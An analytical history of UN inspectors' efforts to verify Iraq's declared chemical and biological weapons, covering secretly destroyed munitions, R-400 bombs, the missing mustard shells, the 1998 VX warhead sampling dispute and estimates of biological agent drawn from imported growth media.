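Iraq declared that in January 1991 it had 127,941 munitions made or bought for chemical or biological use, most of them empty. It said that 56,281 had survived the Gulf War, that the war had destroyed 41,998, and that it had secretly destroyed the other 29,662. UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme* gives the evidence for each type in the last group:

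| Type of munition | Declared secretly destroyed | Accepted from remains and other evidence | Said to have been melted, not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122-mm rockets, empty | 26,500 | 11,500 | 15,000 |
| 250-gauge bombs, empty | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| 250-gauge bombs with riot-control agent | 125 | 125 | – |
| R-400 bombs with a component of sarin | 527 | 527 | – |
| R-400 bombs with biological agent | 157 | Up to 60 | – |
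| R-400 bombs, empty | 308 | – | 308 |
| Special missile warheads | 45 | 43–45 | – |
| **Total** | **29,662** | **About 13,660** | **About 15,900** |

Apart from about 100 of the biological bombs, UNSCOM accepted what Iraq said it had blown up but could not account for what Iraq said it had melted. Iraq showed inspectors ingots as proof that it had melted the empty rockets and the 250-gauge bombs, but UNSCOM considered them inadequate. For the empty R-400s, Iraq offered no evidence that UNSCOM would accept.

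UNSCOM could not count all of the 13,660 munitions it accepted as destroyed, because the demolition had left many of them, including the 11,500 rockets, in too many pieces. Instead, it used physical evidence, Iraqi documents and other sources to conclude that destruction had taken place on roughly the declared scale. This method would not have revealed a few hundred rockets hidden beforehand.

Bombing during the Gulf War created the same problem. UNSCOM saw the completely destroyed hangars where Iraq said it had stored 36,500 empty rockets. It also saw evidence that many rockets had been inside, but could not count them. It accepted, on this kind of evidence, that about 34,000 munitions had been destroyed in the war. Iraq had not chosen how those munitions were destroyed, so the lack of an exact count was not in itself a sign of deception.

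The gap of 15,900 was less serious than it looks, because all the munitions that Iraq said it had melted were empty. UNMOVIC thought that empty munitions could still be useful for chemical weapons if Iraq had stored them properly. But Iraq also had large stocks of similar conventional rocket warheads, which its factories could convert. It could have rebuilt part of its chemical arsenal from those even if it had hidden none of the 15,000 missing rockets.

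UNSCOM was more lenient about some other empty munitions. Iraq said it had filled 15,616 empty artillery shells with explosive and turned them into conventional ammunition. It presented documents in 1998, and inspectors found 1,779 of the converted shells. UNSCOM regarded all 15,616 as accounted for, although its inspectors had found only about one in nine.

UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* (2004) describes 18 rocket warheads designed for chemical agent. In January and February 2003, inspectors found 14 of them and Iraq declared the other four. None showed any sign of prohibited chemicals. Iraq said that it had overlooked the first batch since 1991, and UNMOVIC thought the finds might show that Iraq had no complete inventory of these warheads.

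### The R-400 bombs

The R-400 was an aircraft bomb that Iraq designed in 1990 to drop chemical or biological agents from low altitude. Iraq made the body and attached a parachute tail from an imported conventional bomb to slow the fall. In 1992 Iraq declared that it had made 1,200. After admitting to its biological weapons in 1995, it raised the total to 1,550.

Iraq said it had secretly destroyed about 1,000 of these bombs, including the 157 with biological agent. UNSCOM could not account for about 500 because of the condition the destruction had left them in. UNMOVIC later estimated that at least 300 to 350 were unaccounted for. An Iraqi general told UNSCOM that a list of the bombs' serial numbers and contents had also been destroyed.

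UNSCOM tried to get round the problem by accounting for the bombs' tails. Each R-400 needed one, and Iraq had taken them from the air force's stock of imported bombs. The number of tails Iraq had used on R-400s or could not account for would set a maximum for the number of R-400s, however little was left of the bodies. This would not have shown how many of the bombs contained biological agent.

Iraq provided information on the tails, but inspections ended before UNSCOM had checked it on the ground. UNMOVIC later noted that Iraq probably had more tails from its conventional bombs. Each spare tail that inspectors could not find would have raised the maximum by one.

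Iraq said it had destroyed the filled biological bombs at the Al Aziziyah firing range. UNSCOM dug there in 1997 and identified three intact bombs and fragments of about 20 others, but stopped because of the risk from unexploded munitions. In February 2003 Iraq resumed the excavation, invited UNMOVIC to watch, and recovered 104 bombs, eight of them intact and 96 in pieces. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* adds the 24 that UNSCOM had excavated at the same site, for a total of 128 of the 157 bombs. The Australian Parliament's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* lists the remaining 29 as unaccounted for.

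This was a large improvement on the 60 or fewer that UNSCOM had accepted, but the new count rested mainly on base plates, of which Iraq had recovered 94 by 3 March. Biological and chemical R-400s had identical-looking base plates, and those of the imported conventional bomb may have looked the same too. Inspectors could infer from the plates that 94 bombs had been there, but not that all of them had been biological.

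Other evidence supported Iraq's account of at least some of the bombs. A few of the fragments had a black stripe or traces of an epoxy coating, which Iraq had used to distinguish the biological version, and liquid from two of the intact bombs later tested positive for anthrax DNA. UNMOVIC concluded in *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* that Iraq had destroyed some of its biological weapons at the declared sites, but the commission could not fully confirm the quantities.

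UNMOVIC had not expected the excavation to settle the matter, because it still did not know how many R-400s Iraq had made. Iraq had declared an order for 200 biological bombs, and UNMOVIC could not rule out others. Iraq also said it had destroyed the bomb moulds in 1991, but UNSCOM had found no trace of them.

### The missing mustard shells

Iraq also reported that shortly after the Gulf War it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard, a liquid that blisters the skin and can kill if inhaled. UNSCOM found no trace of them. Iraq argued that it did not need to account for them, because the mustard would have decayed long ago.

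UNSCOM tested this claim on similar shells. In 1997 and 1998 it recovered a dozen mustard-filled shells at a former chemical weapons store. When it sampled them in April 1998, after about seven years, the mustard was still 94 to 97 per cent pure. In February 2003 UNMOVIC drilled into ten leftover shells at Muthanna by remote control and again found high-purity mustard, more than twelve years after Iraq had filled them. If the missing shells still existed, they were probably usable.

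Iraq's argument would have been much stronger for sarin, a nerve agent. Its own quality-control records showed that its sarin had often fallen below the minimum acceptable purity within 3 to 12 months. UNMOVIC therefore considered it unlikely that the sarin in about 4,800 unaccounted-for rocket warheads was still effective. That reduced the danger from those rockets, but inspectors still did not know what had happened to them.

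The missing shells contained only about two tonnes of mustard, whereas UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of nearly 600 tonnes. UNSCOM wanted to resolve the case partly because a good explanation would have made it easier to believe Iraq's claims of other losses that inspectors could not verify.

In March 2003 an Iraqi commission suggested that the 550 mustard shells might never have been missing, because Iraq had based its accounts on approximate figures. Earlier counts made this plausible. Iraq had declared 13,000 filled mustard shells left over after the war, and UNSCOM counted 12,792, a difference of 1.6 per cent. Iraq had declared 6,880 empty rockets, and UNSCOM counted 7,305, a difference of 6 per cent. UNSCOM attributed such differences to the difficulty of counting large piles of weapons. An error of 550 in about 13,550 shells would be 4 per cent, which is between those two. UNMOVIC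 had not yet reviewed the new explanation when its inspectors left.

A larger loss had received less attention. Iraq said a fire in 1988 had destroyed 438 bombs filled with mustard. UNSCOM saw the remains of several hundred and listed all 438 as accounted for. In 2003 UNMOVIC again listed up to 450 mustard bombs as unaccounted for, because UNSCOM had been unable to fully verify the fire. The bombs would have held about 70 tonnes of mustard, some 35 times as much as the missing shells.

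## Laboratory analysis and the dispute over VX

UNSCOM could count and weigh remains to estimate how many warheads Iraq had destroyed, but it needed chemical analysis to determine what the warheads had contained. In 1998 the results led to a public dispute over VX, an extremely deadly nerve agent that persists for a long time where it lands.

### Iraq's changing account

Iraq's declarations of VX grew over five years, as recorded in UNSCOM's *Letter dated 19 February 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998):

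| Date | What Iraq said about VX |
|---|---|
| April–July 1991 | Nothing, in three declarations |
| August 1991 | It had done laboratory research |
| March 1995 | It had made 260 kilograms at its research centre |
| May 1995 | It had made 1,250 kilograms |
| 1996 | It had made 3.9 tonnes, in seven batches at three plants |

Iraq insisted throughout that it had failed to produce usable VX. It said the agent was impure and broke down quickly, so it had never put any into weapons. The only exceptions it admitted were three aerial bombs and a rocket warhead, which it had filled to see how VX behaved in storage and whether it corroded the metal.

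Iraq said it made about 2.4 tonnes of the VX in 1988 and the rest in 1990. According to the report that Türk and van Walsum forwarded, Iraq said that 1.5 tonnes remained in January 1991 and that it later poured this on the ground. But according to UNSCOM's letter of February 1998, Iraq destroyed 3.7 tonnes of degraded VX in the summer of 1991. Perhaps the lower figure leaves out the 1988 batches because they had already degraded.

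Iraq supplied documents on the 1988 production but no verifiable evidence for 1990. It also pointed out that the Muthanna plant's inventories listed no VX at the end of 1990. This proved little, because by Iraq's own account it still had 1.5 tonnes the following month, which the inventories had evidently omitted.

In February 1998, 15 experts from nine countries discussed Iraq's VX work with Iraqi officials in Baghdad. The experts saw no credible technical reason for Iraq to have failed to produce VX. Muthanna had been doing more difficult chemistry on an industrial scale since 1984, and Iraq had assigned six or seven research teams to VX. The experts estimated that Iraq could have made 50 to 100 tonnes before January 1991, though of uncertain quality. They had no direct evidence that it had made that much.

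General Amer al-Sa'adi, who led the Iraqi side, replied that Muthanna had rushed into large-scale production, and that interest and funding had disappeared when the war with Iran ended in 1988. He said his staff had come to understand the problems with VX only while answering UNSCOM's questions.

Al-Sa'adi also made a material-balance argument. Secretly making more VX would have used more of a key ingredient, so some of that ingredient would be missing. UNSCOM had confirmed the destruction of 153 of the 157 tonnes of the ingredient that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed. However, Iraq said that wartime bombing had destroyed another 85 tonnes, and UNSCOM found only enough empty barrels to account for 34 tonnes. The argument also depended on Iraq having declared all its imports. UNSCOM could not verify purchases of several hundred tonnes of VX ingredients because foreign suppliers had not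 provided the information it asked for.

### Sampling the dump site

UNSCOM took its first VX samples in April 1997, after Iraq had identified a production plant and the place where it had dumped the agent. By then the laboratory could not expect to find much VX, because chemical agents break down over time. Their degradation products can last much longer, so chemists identify these compounds and work out what they came from. Some compounds point to one agent, but others could have come from several agents or from something harmless.

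An American laboratory found VX degradation products in the soil and on the equipment, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). This was good evidence that VX had been at the site, but UNSCOM could not say how much. In 1999 it still listed the 1.5 tonnes as unaccounted for.

A faint trace in a soil sample could come from a small spill, or from a large one that rain had mostly washed away. To calculate the original quantity, inspectors would have needed to know how far the liquid had spread, how pure it was, and how much had evaporated, drained away or decayed further in six years. Even then, they would have learned only how much Iraq had dumped. If Iraq had dumped one tonne, the soil would have looked the same whether or not it had hidden another.

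Iraq accepted the results as proof of its account. But the laboratory had also found a stabilizer, a chemical added to slow the breakdown of VX, in some of the soil samples. Iraq had said it used only two grams of stabilizer, for research. A briefing slide in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Chemical Weapons* shows that UNSCOM contrasted the stabilizer finding with Iraq's claim that its VX was unstable. The samples therefore supported Iraq's account of the dumping but cast doubt on its explanation of why production had failed.

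### Traces on the warheads

UNSCOM next tested Iraq's account of its special warheads. Iraq said that 25 of the 45 it had secretly destroyed had contained biological agents, and that the other 20 had contained only a mixture of alcohols meant as a component of a nerve agent other than VX.

In April 1998 UNSCOM decided to send fragments of the warheads abroad for testing. Iraq at first refused to release them, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998). In May the fragments went to the US Army laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland, that had tested the soil. In June the laboratory reported VX degradation products in 11 of 46 samples, according to the Acronym Institute. The chemicals resembled those from the dump site, and UNSCOM's report also mentions degradation products of the stabilizer.

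Butler told reporters that the result was "utterly unambiguous" and proved that Iraq had put VX into a weapon. According to the Acronym Institute, Iraq said American scientists had fabricated the result. Iraq had accepted the same laboratory's findings from the dump site, which supported Iraq's account.

In July UNSCOM brought international experts to Baghdad to review the results with Iraqi officials. The experts judged the results valid. UNSCOM's two reports of October 1998 differ on Iraq's response. According to the first, Iraq did not challenge the analysis but still denied having weaponized VX, while according to the second, Iraq could not accept the results. Butler raised VX again in Baghdad on 3 August, but no further talks took place. Two days later Iraq suspended cooperation with UNSCOM's disarmament work.

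By then UNSCOM had arranged more tests. The American laboratory received samples from 43 other fragments of the 20 warheads that Iraq said had held alcohols, and laboratories in France and Switzerland received samples from 40 more. By September the press was reporting that the French and Swiss laboratories had failed to confirm the American finding. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998), a Pentagon spokesman said the United States stood by the finding.

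The full results were more complicated:

| Tests | VX degradation products | Other possible traces of nerve agent | Degradation products of a decontaminant | Unidentified compounds without phosphorus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first round | 11 of 46 samples | None reported | None | None |
| United States, second round | None | None | 5 samples | Many samples |
| France | None confirmed | 1 sample | Found | Many samples |
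| Switzerland | None | None | Found | Many samples |

All three laboratories found degradation products of a decontaminant, a chemical used to neutralise dangerous agents. They also found the same unidentified compounds. Only the American laboratory found degradation products that it attributed specifically to VX, and only in its first round. The compound in the French sample could have come from VX or from another nerve agent such as sarin. French experts thought it might also have come from a detergent, though their American colleagues knew of no commercial product containing such a compound.

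On 22 and 23 October 1998, 21 experts from seven countries, including China and Russia, met in New York with UNSCOM specialists to assess the results. In a report they adopted unanimously, they called all the data "conclusive and valid". They concluded that the VX degradation products conflicted with Iraq's declaration that the warheads had never held any chemical warfare agent, and that the traces of decontaminant did not support Iraq's claim that the containers had held only alcohols. The experts asked Iraq to explain first the origin and history of the fragments, and then the traces of nerve agent.

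Some press accounts went further than the experts' report. Reuters reported that the experts had confirmed the American tests, and a Los Angeles Times headline, *Panel Concludes Iraq Lied About Nerve Gas Arsenal*, presented a conflict with Iraq's declarations as a finding that Iraq had lied. The experts had accepted the American measurements as sound, but no other laboratory had reproduced them. They also did not say in their report how many warheads had contained VX, or that Iraq still had any.

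### Why the results differed

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two rounds of results. About a quarter of the first American samples tested positive for VX products, and at that rate the second round of 43 should have produced about ten positives rather than none. If every fragment had had the same independent chance of testing positive, the odds of finding none would have been less than one in 100,000. The real odds were higher, because the traces might have come from only a few warheads, but the two sets of samples probably differed in some systematic way.

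The test results may have differed partly because the samples came from different fragments. The first round covered all 45 warheads, and the later rounds covered only the 20 that Iraq said had held alcohols. If most of the positive samples came from the other 25, the later tests could easily have missed the VX. This explanation would not have cleared Iraq, because Iraq had declared those 25 as biological warheads.

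UNSCOM may also have collected the later samples differently. It sent whole fragments abroad in the first round, but its report of 6 October describes the later samples as wipes taken from remnants that stayed in Iraq. A wipe collects what is on the surface and might miss residue in cracks or under corrosion. However, Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq And UNSCOM Wait for Final VX Verdict* (1998) reported that a UN team left Iraq in July with 80 fragments for the French and Swiss laboratories. Britain's Iraq Inquiry describes both laboratories as testing samples from the same 40.

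Weathering could have removed traces from some pieces and not others, since the wreckage had been in the desert for almost seven years. It could also have left traces too small for a laboratory to detect, which a negative result does not rule out. But weathering does not explain how the decontaminant got onto the later samples, or why the first set had none.

Decontamination explains more of the pattern, because cleaning a fragment could remove traces of the agent and leave traces of the decontaminant. But if Iraq had cleaned the warheads before destroying them in 1991, the first set of samples should probably have shown traces of the decontaminant too. Or someone may have cleaned the remaining fragments between the two rounds of sampling. Butler had given Iraq the first results in mid-June, and UNSCOM took the later samples in June and July. Reuters thought the experts' report hinted at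 this. The experts may have had it in mind when they asked about the history of the fragments, but they wrote only that the difference between the two sets had "no obvious explanation".

The American laboratory could have made a mistake. It had already handled soil from the dump site containing similar chemicals, so contamination between samples was a reasonable concern. The laboratory reviewed its work and reported no contamination or other error, but this review was not independent. Iraq's charge of deliberate fabrication is harder to believe, because the same laboratory reported finding no VX products in its second round.

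Finally, something other than VX could have left the compounds. Rangwala (2003) quotes UNMOVIC's March 2003 assessment that the chemical could have come from ingredients of nerve agent or, some experts thought, from a detergent. A detergent would be an innocent explanation but would not account for traces of the stabilizer. Ingredients of nerve agent would contradict Iraq's claim that the warheads had held only alcohols. Rangwala also writes that the other two laboratories tested the same material and found no traces of nerve agent. But UNSCOM reported that most of the fragments those laboratories tested were new, and that the French laboratory found one possible trace.

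### What the traces could prove

An anonymous source told the news agency IPS (1998) that Iraq would have had no need to decontaminate the warheads if they had never contained a chemical such as VX. The French experts suggested that Iraq might instead have used the decontaminant to destroy biological agents.

UNSCOM and other experts pointed out that Iraq had said these fragments came from the burial site of the chemical warheads, and had declared using different chemicals on its biological agents. If the French were right, Iraq had therefore given a false account of its biological warheads instead. Either way, the decontaminant was evidence against Iraq's declaration, but it did not show that the warheads had contained VX.

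The VX degradation products were more specific. If the first American result was sound and the traces had come from inside the warheads, one positive fragment was enough to disprove the claim that Iraq had never filled them with a chemical agent. But the residue on that fragment would have been much the same whether Iraq had filled one warhead or twenty. The laboratory also could not determine whether Iraq had made 3.9 tonnes of VX or 50, or whether any was left in 1998.

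The result nevertheless weakened another part of UNSCOM's account, the number of special warheads. UNSCOM said it needed Iraq to explain the VX before it could judge whether the remains it had recovered accounted for every special warhead Iraq had made. If Iraq had misstated what the warheads contained, it might also have misstated how many there were.

### Later findings and new rules for sampling

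Neither UNMOVIC nor the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), which searched Iraq after the invasion, resolved the dispute. UNMOVIC listed VX among the key remaining disarmament tasks in March 2003. Its *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) attributed the VX finding to one national laboratory and noted that Iraq disputed it. It described the French result as a possible trace of a nerve agent, "but not necessarily VX".

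According to UNMOVIC, the ISG also reported that Iraq had not adequately explained its production of VX or its use of VX in weapons. *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, in Arms Control Today, reports the ISG's broader conclusion that Iraq destroyed its chemical stockpiles after the Gulf War. These findings are compatible, because Iraq could have filled warheads with VX, lied about it and still had none left by 2003.

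UNMOVIC thought inspectors should have taken samples routinely and much earlier. UNSCOM had first examined some of the warhead fragments in 1992 but did not test them thoroughly until 1998. Early samples could also mislead. In September 1991 inspectors took several samples at Al Hakam, a site Iraq presented as a civilian biological plant, and a laboratory found no biological warfare agent in them. In 1995 Iraq admitted it had produced such agents there. UNMOVIC warned that inspectors could easily misinterpret negative results and that the inspected state could exploit those results. It recommended taking samples at more points, including around a site, and keeping them until more sensitive methods became available.

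UNMOVIC also changed its procedures so that at least two outside laboratories would analyse every sample independently, with a record of who had handled it. Iraq would receive one portion and UNMOVIC would keep another for reference. If UNSCOM had divided the first warhead samples this way, the French and Swiss laboratories could have tested portions of the 11 samples in which the Americans found VX products. Different results would have pointed to a problem in a laboratory, while matching results would have made Iraq's charge of fabrication much harder to defend.

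## Estimating biological agent output from imported growth media

Iraq had cleaned its biological weapons plants before the first biological inspectors arrived in 1991, so there was little for laboratories to find. But Iraq could not alter its suppliers' sales records, and UNSCOM learned from sources outside the country how much growth media it had imported. Growth media are the nutrients in which laboratories and factories culture bacteria, and Iraq had bought far more than its civilian institutions could use. In 1995 this evidence led Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents. UNSCOM later used the same data to estimate how much Iraq had made, but the results were much weaker.

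### The imports that exposed the programme

Until July 1995, Iraq said it had done only a little defensive research. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq claimed ten people had worked on the programme from 1985 to the autumn of 1990 and had written ten basic papers on three bacteria. Iraq acknowledged importing very large quantities of growth media in 1988 but did not explain why.

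Iraq imported more than 40 tonnes of growth media in total, according to the report that Türk and van Walsum forwarded, and UNSCOM could confirm the four largest orders. Hospitals use growth media to identify infections, but they need little of it and usually buy it in packets of less than a kilogram. Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

Iraq had prepared a cover story for its imported growth media. In June 1991, before the first biological inspection, it moved leftover media from Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, to a state company that supplied drugs to hospitals. Officials then drew up papers claiming that the media already used to make weapons had gone to hospitals in outlying regions where there had been riots, so that nobody could trace it.

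UNSCOM did not accept this. In April 1995 it told the Security Council that Iraq had not shown any legitimate use for the materials, and that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought and used them to make biological agent (United Nations, *Note by the Secretary-General*, 1995). It also presented its evidence to Iraq, which admitted on 1 July that it had used the media to produce bulk quantities of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that causes paralysis. *Unveiling the horrors* (1995), a July press report in Down To Earth, put the amount of media in question at 17 tonnes.

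Other methods had failed to expose the programme. According to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, inspectors visited many sites that governments had reported as suspicious, but none belonged to the programme. Al Hakam was not among the reported sites. Inspectors who went there noticed its air defences and bunkers but found no proof of what it had made.

The import evidence succeeded because the excess was so large that UNSCOM did not need to know Iraq's civilian demand precisely or what had happened to every drum. Even if UNSCOM's figures had been wrong by several tonnes, Iraq would still have had far more media than it could explain. But the imports could not show which agents Iraq had made, where it had made them or whether it had put them into weapons, which Iraq did not admit until August.

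### What happened to the media

To estimate Iraq's output, UNSCOM had to establish how much media Iraq had used. Iraq's declaration of September 1997 gave these figures for the four main types:

| Kilograms | Casein | Thioglycollate broth | Yeast extract | Peptone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 17,554 | 6,036 | 7,070 | 1,500 |
| Used to make agent | 7,074 | 4,130 | 1,964 | 45 |
| Lost or wasted | 145 | 58 | 15 | 705 |
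| Left in 1991 | 10,335 | 1,848 | 5,090 | 750 |
| **UNSCOM's minimum unaccounted for** | **460** | **80** | **520** | **1,100** |

Iraq's figures for each type of growth media add up to within a kilogram, but Iraq acknowledged that it had calculated the amount used from the amount of agent it said it had made, with an allowance for failed batches. UNSCOM therefore could not use the consumption figures to check the production figures. Iraq's account of its Scud propellant had the same flaw.

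The figures for media left in 1991 appeared to come from an inventory Iraq made in 1995. Between those years, Iraq had used some media for civilian work and bought more peptone locally.

The losses were even harder to believe. Iraq said that in January 1991, during the Gulf War, it had moved Al Hakam's headquarters and some of the media to a school about 30 kilometres away, where thieves then broke in and stole or damaged some of the media. Nobody had investigated, and Iraq said it could no longer recall the types or amounts. Yet its declaration listed more than 900 kilograms as lost, including 705 kilograms of peptone. UNSCOM thought Iraq had chosen the peptone figure to bring the balance to zero. It said it had reason to believe no media had ever been at the school, but did not say what the reason was, and elsewhere in the same report it called the theft only "probably" untrue.

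Iraq also said it had burned and buried some damaged media beside Al Hakam before the inspectors came. UNSCOM visited the site in 1995 and confirmed this, but could not tell how much Iraq had burned.

Even the destruction that UNSCOM supervised left doubts. In 1996 it collected and destroyed 22 tonnes of growth media from several sites, some of which had probably never belonged to the weapons programme. UNSCOM's inventory broadly agreed with Iraq's for casein and thioglycollate broth. For yeast extract and peptone, the inventories differed greatly because Iraq had opened most of the containers and many had wrong or duplicate labels. Depending on what it assumed about the labels, UNSCOM may have destroyed as little as 200 kilograms of peptone or as much as 470, compared with the 625 implied by Iraq's declaration.

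The state drug company's records might have been a better check for UNSCOM. If Iraq had sent all its leftover media there in June 1991, the company's stock would have shown how much remained. UNSCOM could then have subtracted this from the imports to find how much Iraq had used, without relying on what Iraq said about production. But in July 1998 Iraq said that it had kept some of the media at Al Hakam, without recording the amount. For yeast extract, it gave unconfirmed figures of 4,000 kilograms kept and 1,807 kilograms sent to the company. The total is 717 kilograms more than Iraq had declared as left over, a larger discrepancy than the 520 kilograms that UNSCOM listed as missing.

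The import figures were the only firm part of the account, and even they were incomplete. UNSCOM knew of more than 600 kilograms of imported media that Iraq had not declared. It made its own estimate of the missing media by adding this amount to the declared imports, then subtracting what Iraq said it had used or lost and what UNSCOM had destroyed. For peptone, it rejected Iraq's claim of theft and counted the reportedly stolen amount as missing.

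UNSCOM did not publish every step of the calculation, but the peptone figure can be roughly reconstructed. Iraq declared 1,500 kilograms and left out at least one order of 100 kilograms. Subtracting the 45 kilograms used and the highest estimate of what UNSCOM destroyed, 470 kilograms, from the total of 1,600 leaves 1,085, close to UNSCOM's 1,100. If the theft happened, only about 400 kilograms were missing. If it did not happen and UNSCOM destroyed only 200 kilograms, more than 1,300 were missing.

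### From missing media to maximum output

UNSCOM then worked out how much agent Iraq could have made from the missing media. It also gave a broader assessment of each agent, which took account of Iraq's equipment as well:

| Agent | Declared output (litres) | Possible extra output from the missing media | UNSCOM's broader assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | 19,180 | 1,200 litres, or 6 per cent | Could be at least double the declared amount |
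| Anthrax spores | 8,445 | 26,000 litres, or over 3 times the declared amount | Could be at least 3 times greater |
| *Clostridium perfringens*, which causes gas gangrene | 340 | 5,500 litres, or about 16 times the declared amount | Could be at least 15 times the declared amount |
| Aflatoxin, a poison from mould | 2,200 | Not calculated | Iraq could not have made this much with the means it declared |

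The figures in the third column are upper bounds, and they depend on several assumptions:

- Iraq still had all the missing media to use, so none of it had burned at Al Hakam or gone uncounted in the supervised destruction.
- Iraq used all of it to make agent, and used each type for the agent in question.
- No batch failed and nothing spoiled.
- Iraq had enough equipment and staff to process it, which could mean running its fermenters, the tanks in which it grew bacteria, at times when it said they were idle.

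The assumptions matter most for anthrax. The missing yeast extract was only about 7 per cent of what Iraq declared it had acquired. But Iraq said it had used 185 kilograms of yeast extract to make anthrax, against 1,768 for botulinum toxin, and that more than five tonnes had been left over in 1991. A modest error in counting a stock of seven tonnes could therefore produce an estimate of undeclared anthrax several times the declared output. Yeast extract was also one of the two types of growth media that UNSCOM had found hardest to count.

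If half of the missing yeast extract had been in the mislabelled containers that UNSCOM destroyed, and one batch in five had failed, the extra anthrax would fall from 26,000 litres to 10,400. If all of it had been in those containers, there would have been no extra anthrax. But UNSCOM regarded 520 kilograms as a minimum and thought the true gap was probably much larger. It had combined a low estimate of the missing media with the most productive use of it, so 26,000 litres was the maximum for 520 kilograms, and Iraq could have made more if the gap was larger.

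The upper bounds for different agents cannot be added together, because making more botulinum toxin would have left Iraq with less yeast extract for anthrax.

UNSCOM gave two very different estimates of Iraq's possible botulinum toxin output and did not reconcile them. The missing media would have made 6 per cent more than Iraq declared, but UNSCOM's broader assessment was that output could have been at least double the declared amount. Batches that Iraq said had failed may explain part of the difference. UNSCOM considered the number of failures excessive, and if some had succeeded, Iraq could have made more toxin from media it had already declared as used.

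Equipment capacity provided another upper bound. UNSCOM calculated that the fermenters at Al Hakam could initially have produced about 80,000 litres of concentrated agent a year if Iraq had run them continuously, nearly three times all the bacterial agent that Iraq declared for the whole programme. Iraq said that the fermenters had often stood idle for lack of spare parts or for an overhaul. UNSCOM had evidence that spare parts were available. It also doubted that there were long idle periods after August 1990, when Hussein Kamel had ordered the biological plants to produce as much as they could.

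Combining the two limits gives a tighter bound than the media alone. Iraq's declared anthrax and the 26,000 extra litres add up to about 34,000 litres. Iraq started making anthrax on an industrial scale in September 1990 and evacuated Al Hakam's headquarters in late January 1991. In those five months, the plant could have made about 33,000 litres of all agents combined at its initial capacity, and it was also making botulinum toxin. To make all 34,000 litres of anthrax, Iraq would have had to start earlier, expand the plant's capacity or use another site.

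Iraq could plausibly have made anthrax at another site. UNSCOM found traces of it on a fermenter and two tanks at a vaccine plant in Baghdad where Iraq said it had made only botulinum toxin. Iraq's explanation did not convince the inspectors. But the traces, like those of VX at the dump site, could not show how much agent Iraq had made.

UNSCOM thought Iraq had probably overstated its aflatoxin production. The declared 2,200 litres came from Al Hakam's annual report for 1990, which did not mention where or how Iraq had made the aflatoxin. Experts judged that Iraq could not have made that much with the staff and equipment it described. Iraq might have concealed a larger operation, but officials might also have exaggerated their output to impress their superiors.

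### A ceiling quoted as an estimate

UNSCOM's figures for the missing media were upper bounds, meaning the most agent Iraq could have made under favourable assumptions. Other people later quoted them as if they were estimates of how much Iraq probably made, but an estimate has to allow for failed batches, idle equipment and lost materials.

In September 2002, the US State Department wrote that UNSCOM's experts had concluded that Iraq "actually produced" two to four times as much of most agents as it had declared, although UNSCOM had written that the quantities "could be" that much greater. In January 2003, President Bush told Congress that, according to the United Nations, Iraq had had materials for more than 38,000 litres of botulinum toxin. That is double Iraq's declared output, in line with UNSCOM's broader assessment. But UNSCOM calculated that the missing growth media would have brought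 the total to only about 20,400 litres.

UNSCOM's wording was partly to blame, because writing that output could be "at least" three times greater made a ceiling sound like a minimum. Elsewhere in the report, UNSCOM made the stronger claim that Iraq's production figures were apparently "considerably understated", so it did suspect that Iraq had made more than it declared. But the critics are right that it never calculated a most likely amount.

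The inspectors' main defence was that Iraq's figures were no better. Iraq had no production records for 1987 to 1989 or for 1991, so it relied on the annual report for 1990 and extrapolated to earlier years. Even for 1990, some of the report's information differed from what Iraq had declared. If UNSCOM had accepted the declared output as its best estimate, it would have been relying on calculations that Iraq made years later to fit the rest of its account.

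This defence is stronger for botulinum toxin than for anthrax. Iraq had made botulinum toxin since 1988, so much of that production fell outside the year the report covered. Industrial production of anthrax began only in September 1990, and the report covered most of it. UNMOVIC's working document of March 2003 treated the annual report as credible and concentrated on the first two weeks of January 1991, for which there were no records. UNMOVIC calculated that Iraq could have made about 7,000 litres of undeclared anthrax in that time. This was also an upper bound, but it was only about a quarter of UNSCOM's figure because UNMOVIC had accepted the annual report. UNMOVIC also thought too little media was missing for Iraq to have made significant undeclared amounts of botulinum toxin.

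None of these figures measured what Iraq still had, because Iraq might have made extra agent and destroyed it with the rest, or kept the media unused. Manufacturers told UNSCOM that the media could still be usable after its expiry date if kept dry. In its later summary, UNMOVIC reported some evidence that Iraq might have made more agent than it declared, but concluded that Iraq appeared to have destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991.

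### Why UNSCOM presented no biological balance

UNSCOM published a minimum figure for missing media but declined to present a material balance for the whole biological programme. A full balance would have had to track how much media became agent and how much agent went into bombs and warheads. UNSCOM could not confirm the quantities at any of these stages, and Iraq had calculated many of them from one another.

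Iraq calculated how much agent it had put into weapons by multiplying the number of weapons by the volume each held, but it admitted that its figures for how many bombs it had filled with each agent were "guesses". The amounts of botulinum toxin and anthrax it said it destroyed are within about ten litres of what is left after subtracting the amounts it declared as filled, tested or spilled. UNSCOM found nothing to support the quantities destroyed and called them "contrived".

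In July 1998 Iraq showed how easily it could adjust such an account. It had declared filling five missile warheads with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin, but UNSCOM's laboratories found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a senior Iraqi official then reversed the figures, saying that 16 had held anthrax and five botulinum toxin. This contradicted what the Iraqis who had filled and destroyed the warheads had been telling UNSCOM for three years.

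After reversing the declared contents of most of its biological warheads, Iraq insisted that the total amounts of agent it had produced and put into weapons were unchanged. At the volumes it had declared for each weapon, that was possible only if it also changed the declared contents of its bombs, to about 31 anthrax bombs instead of 50 and about 119 botulinum bombs instead of 100. An Iraqi official suggested changes in that direction, but Iraq offered no documents to support them. Iraq's account of its agent still balanced after the reversal.

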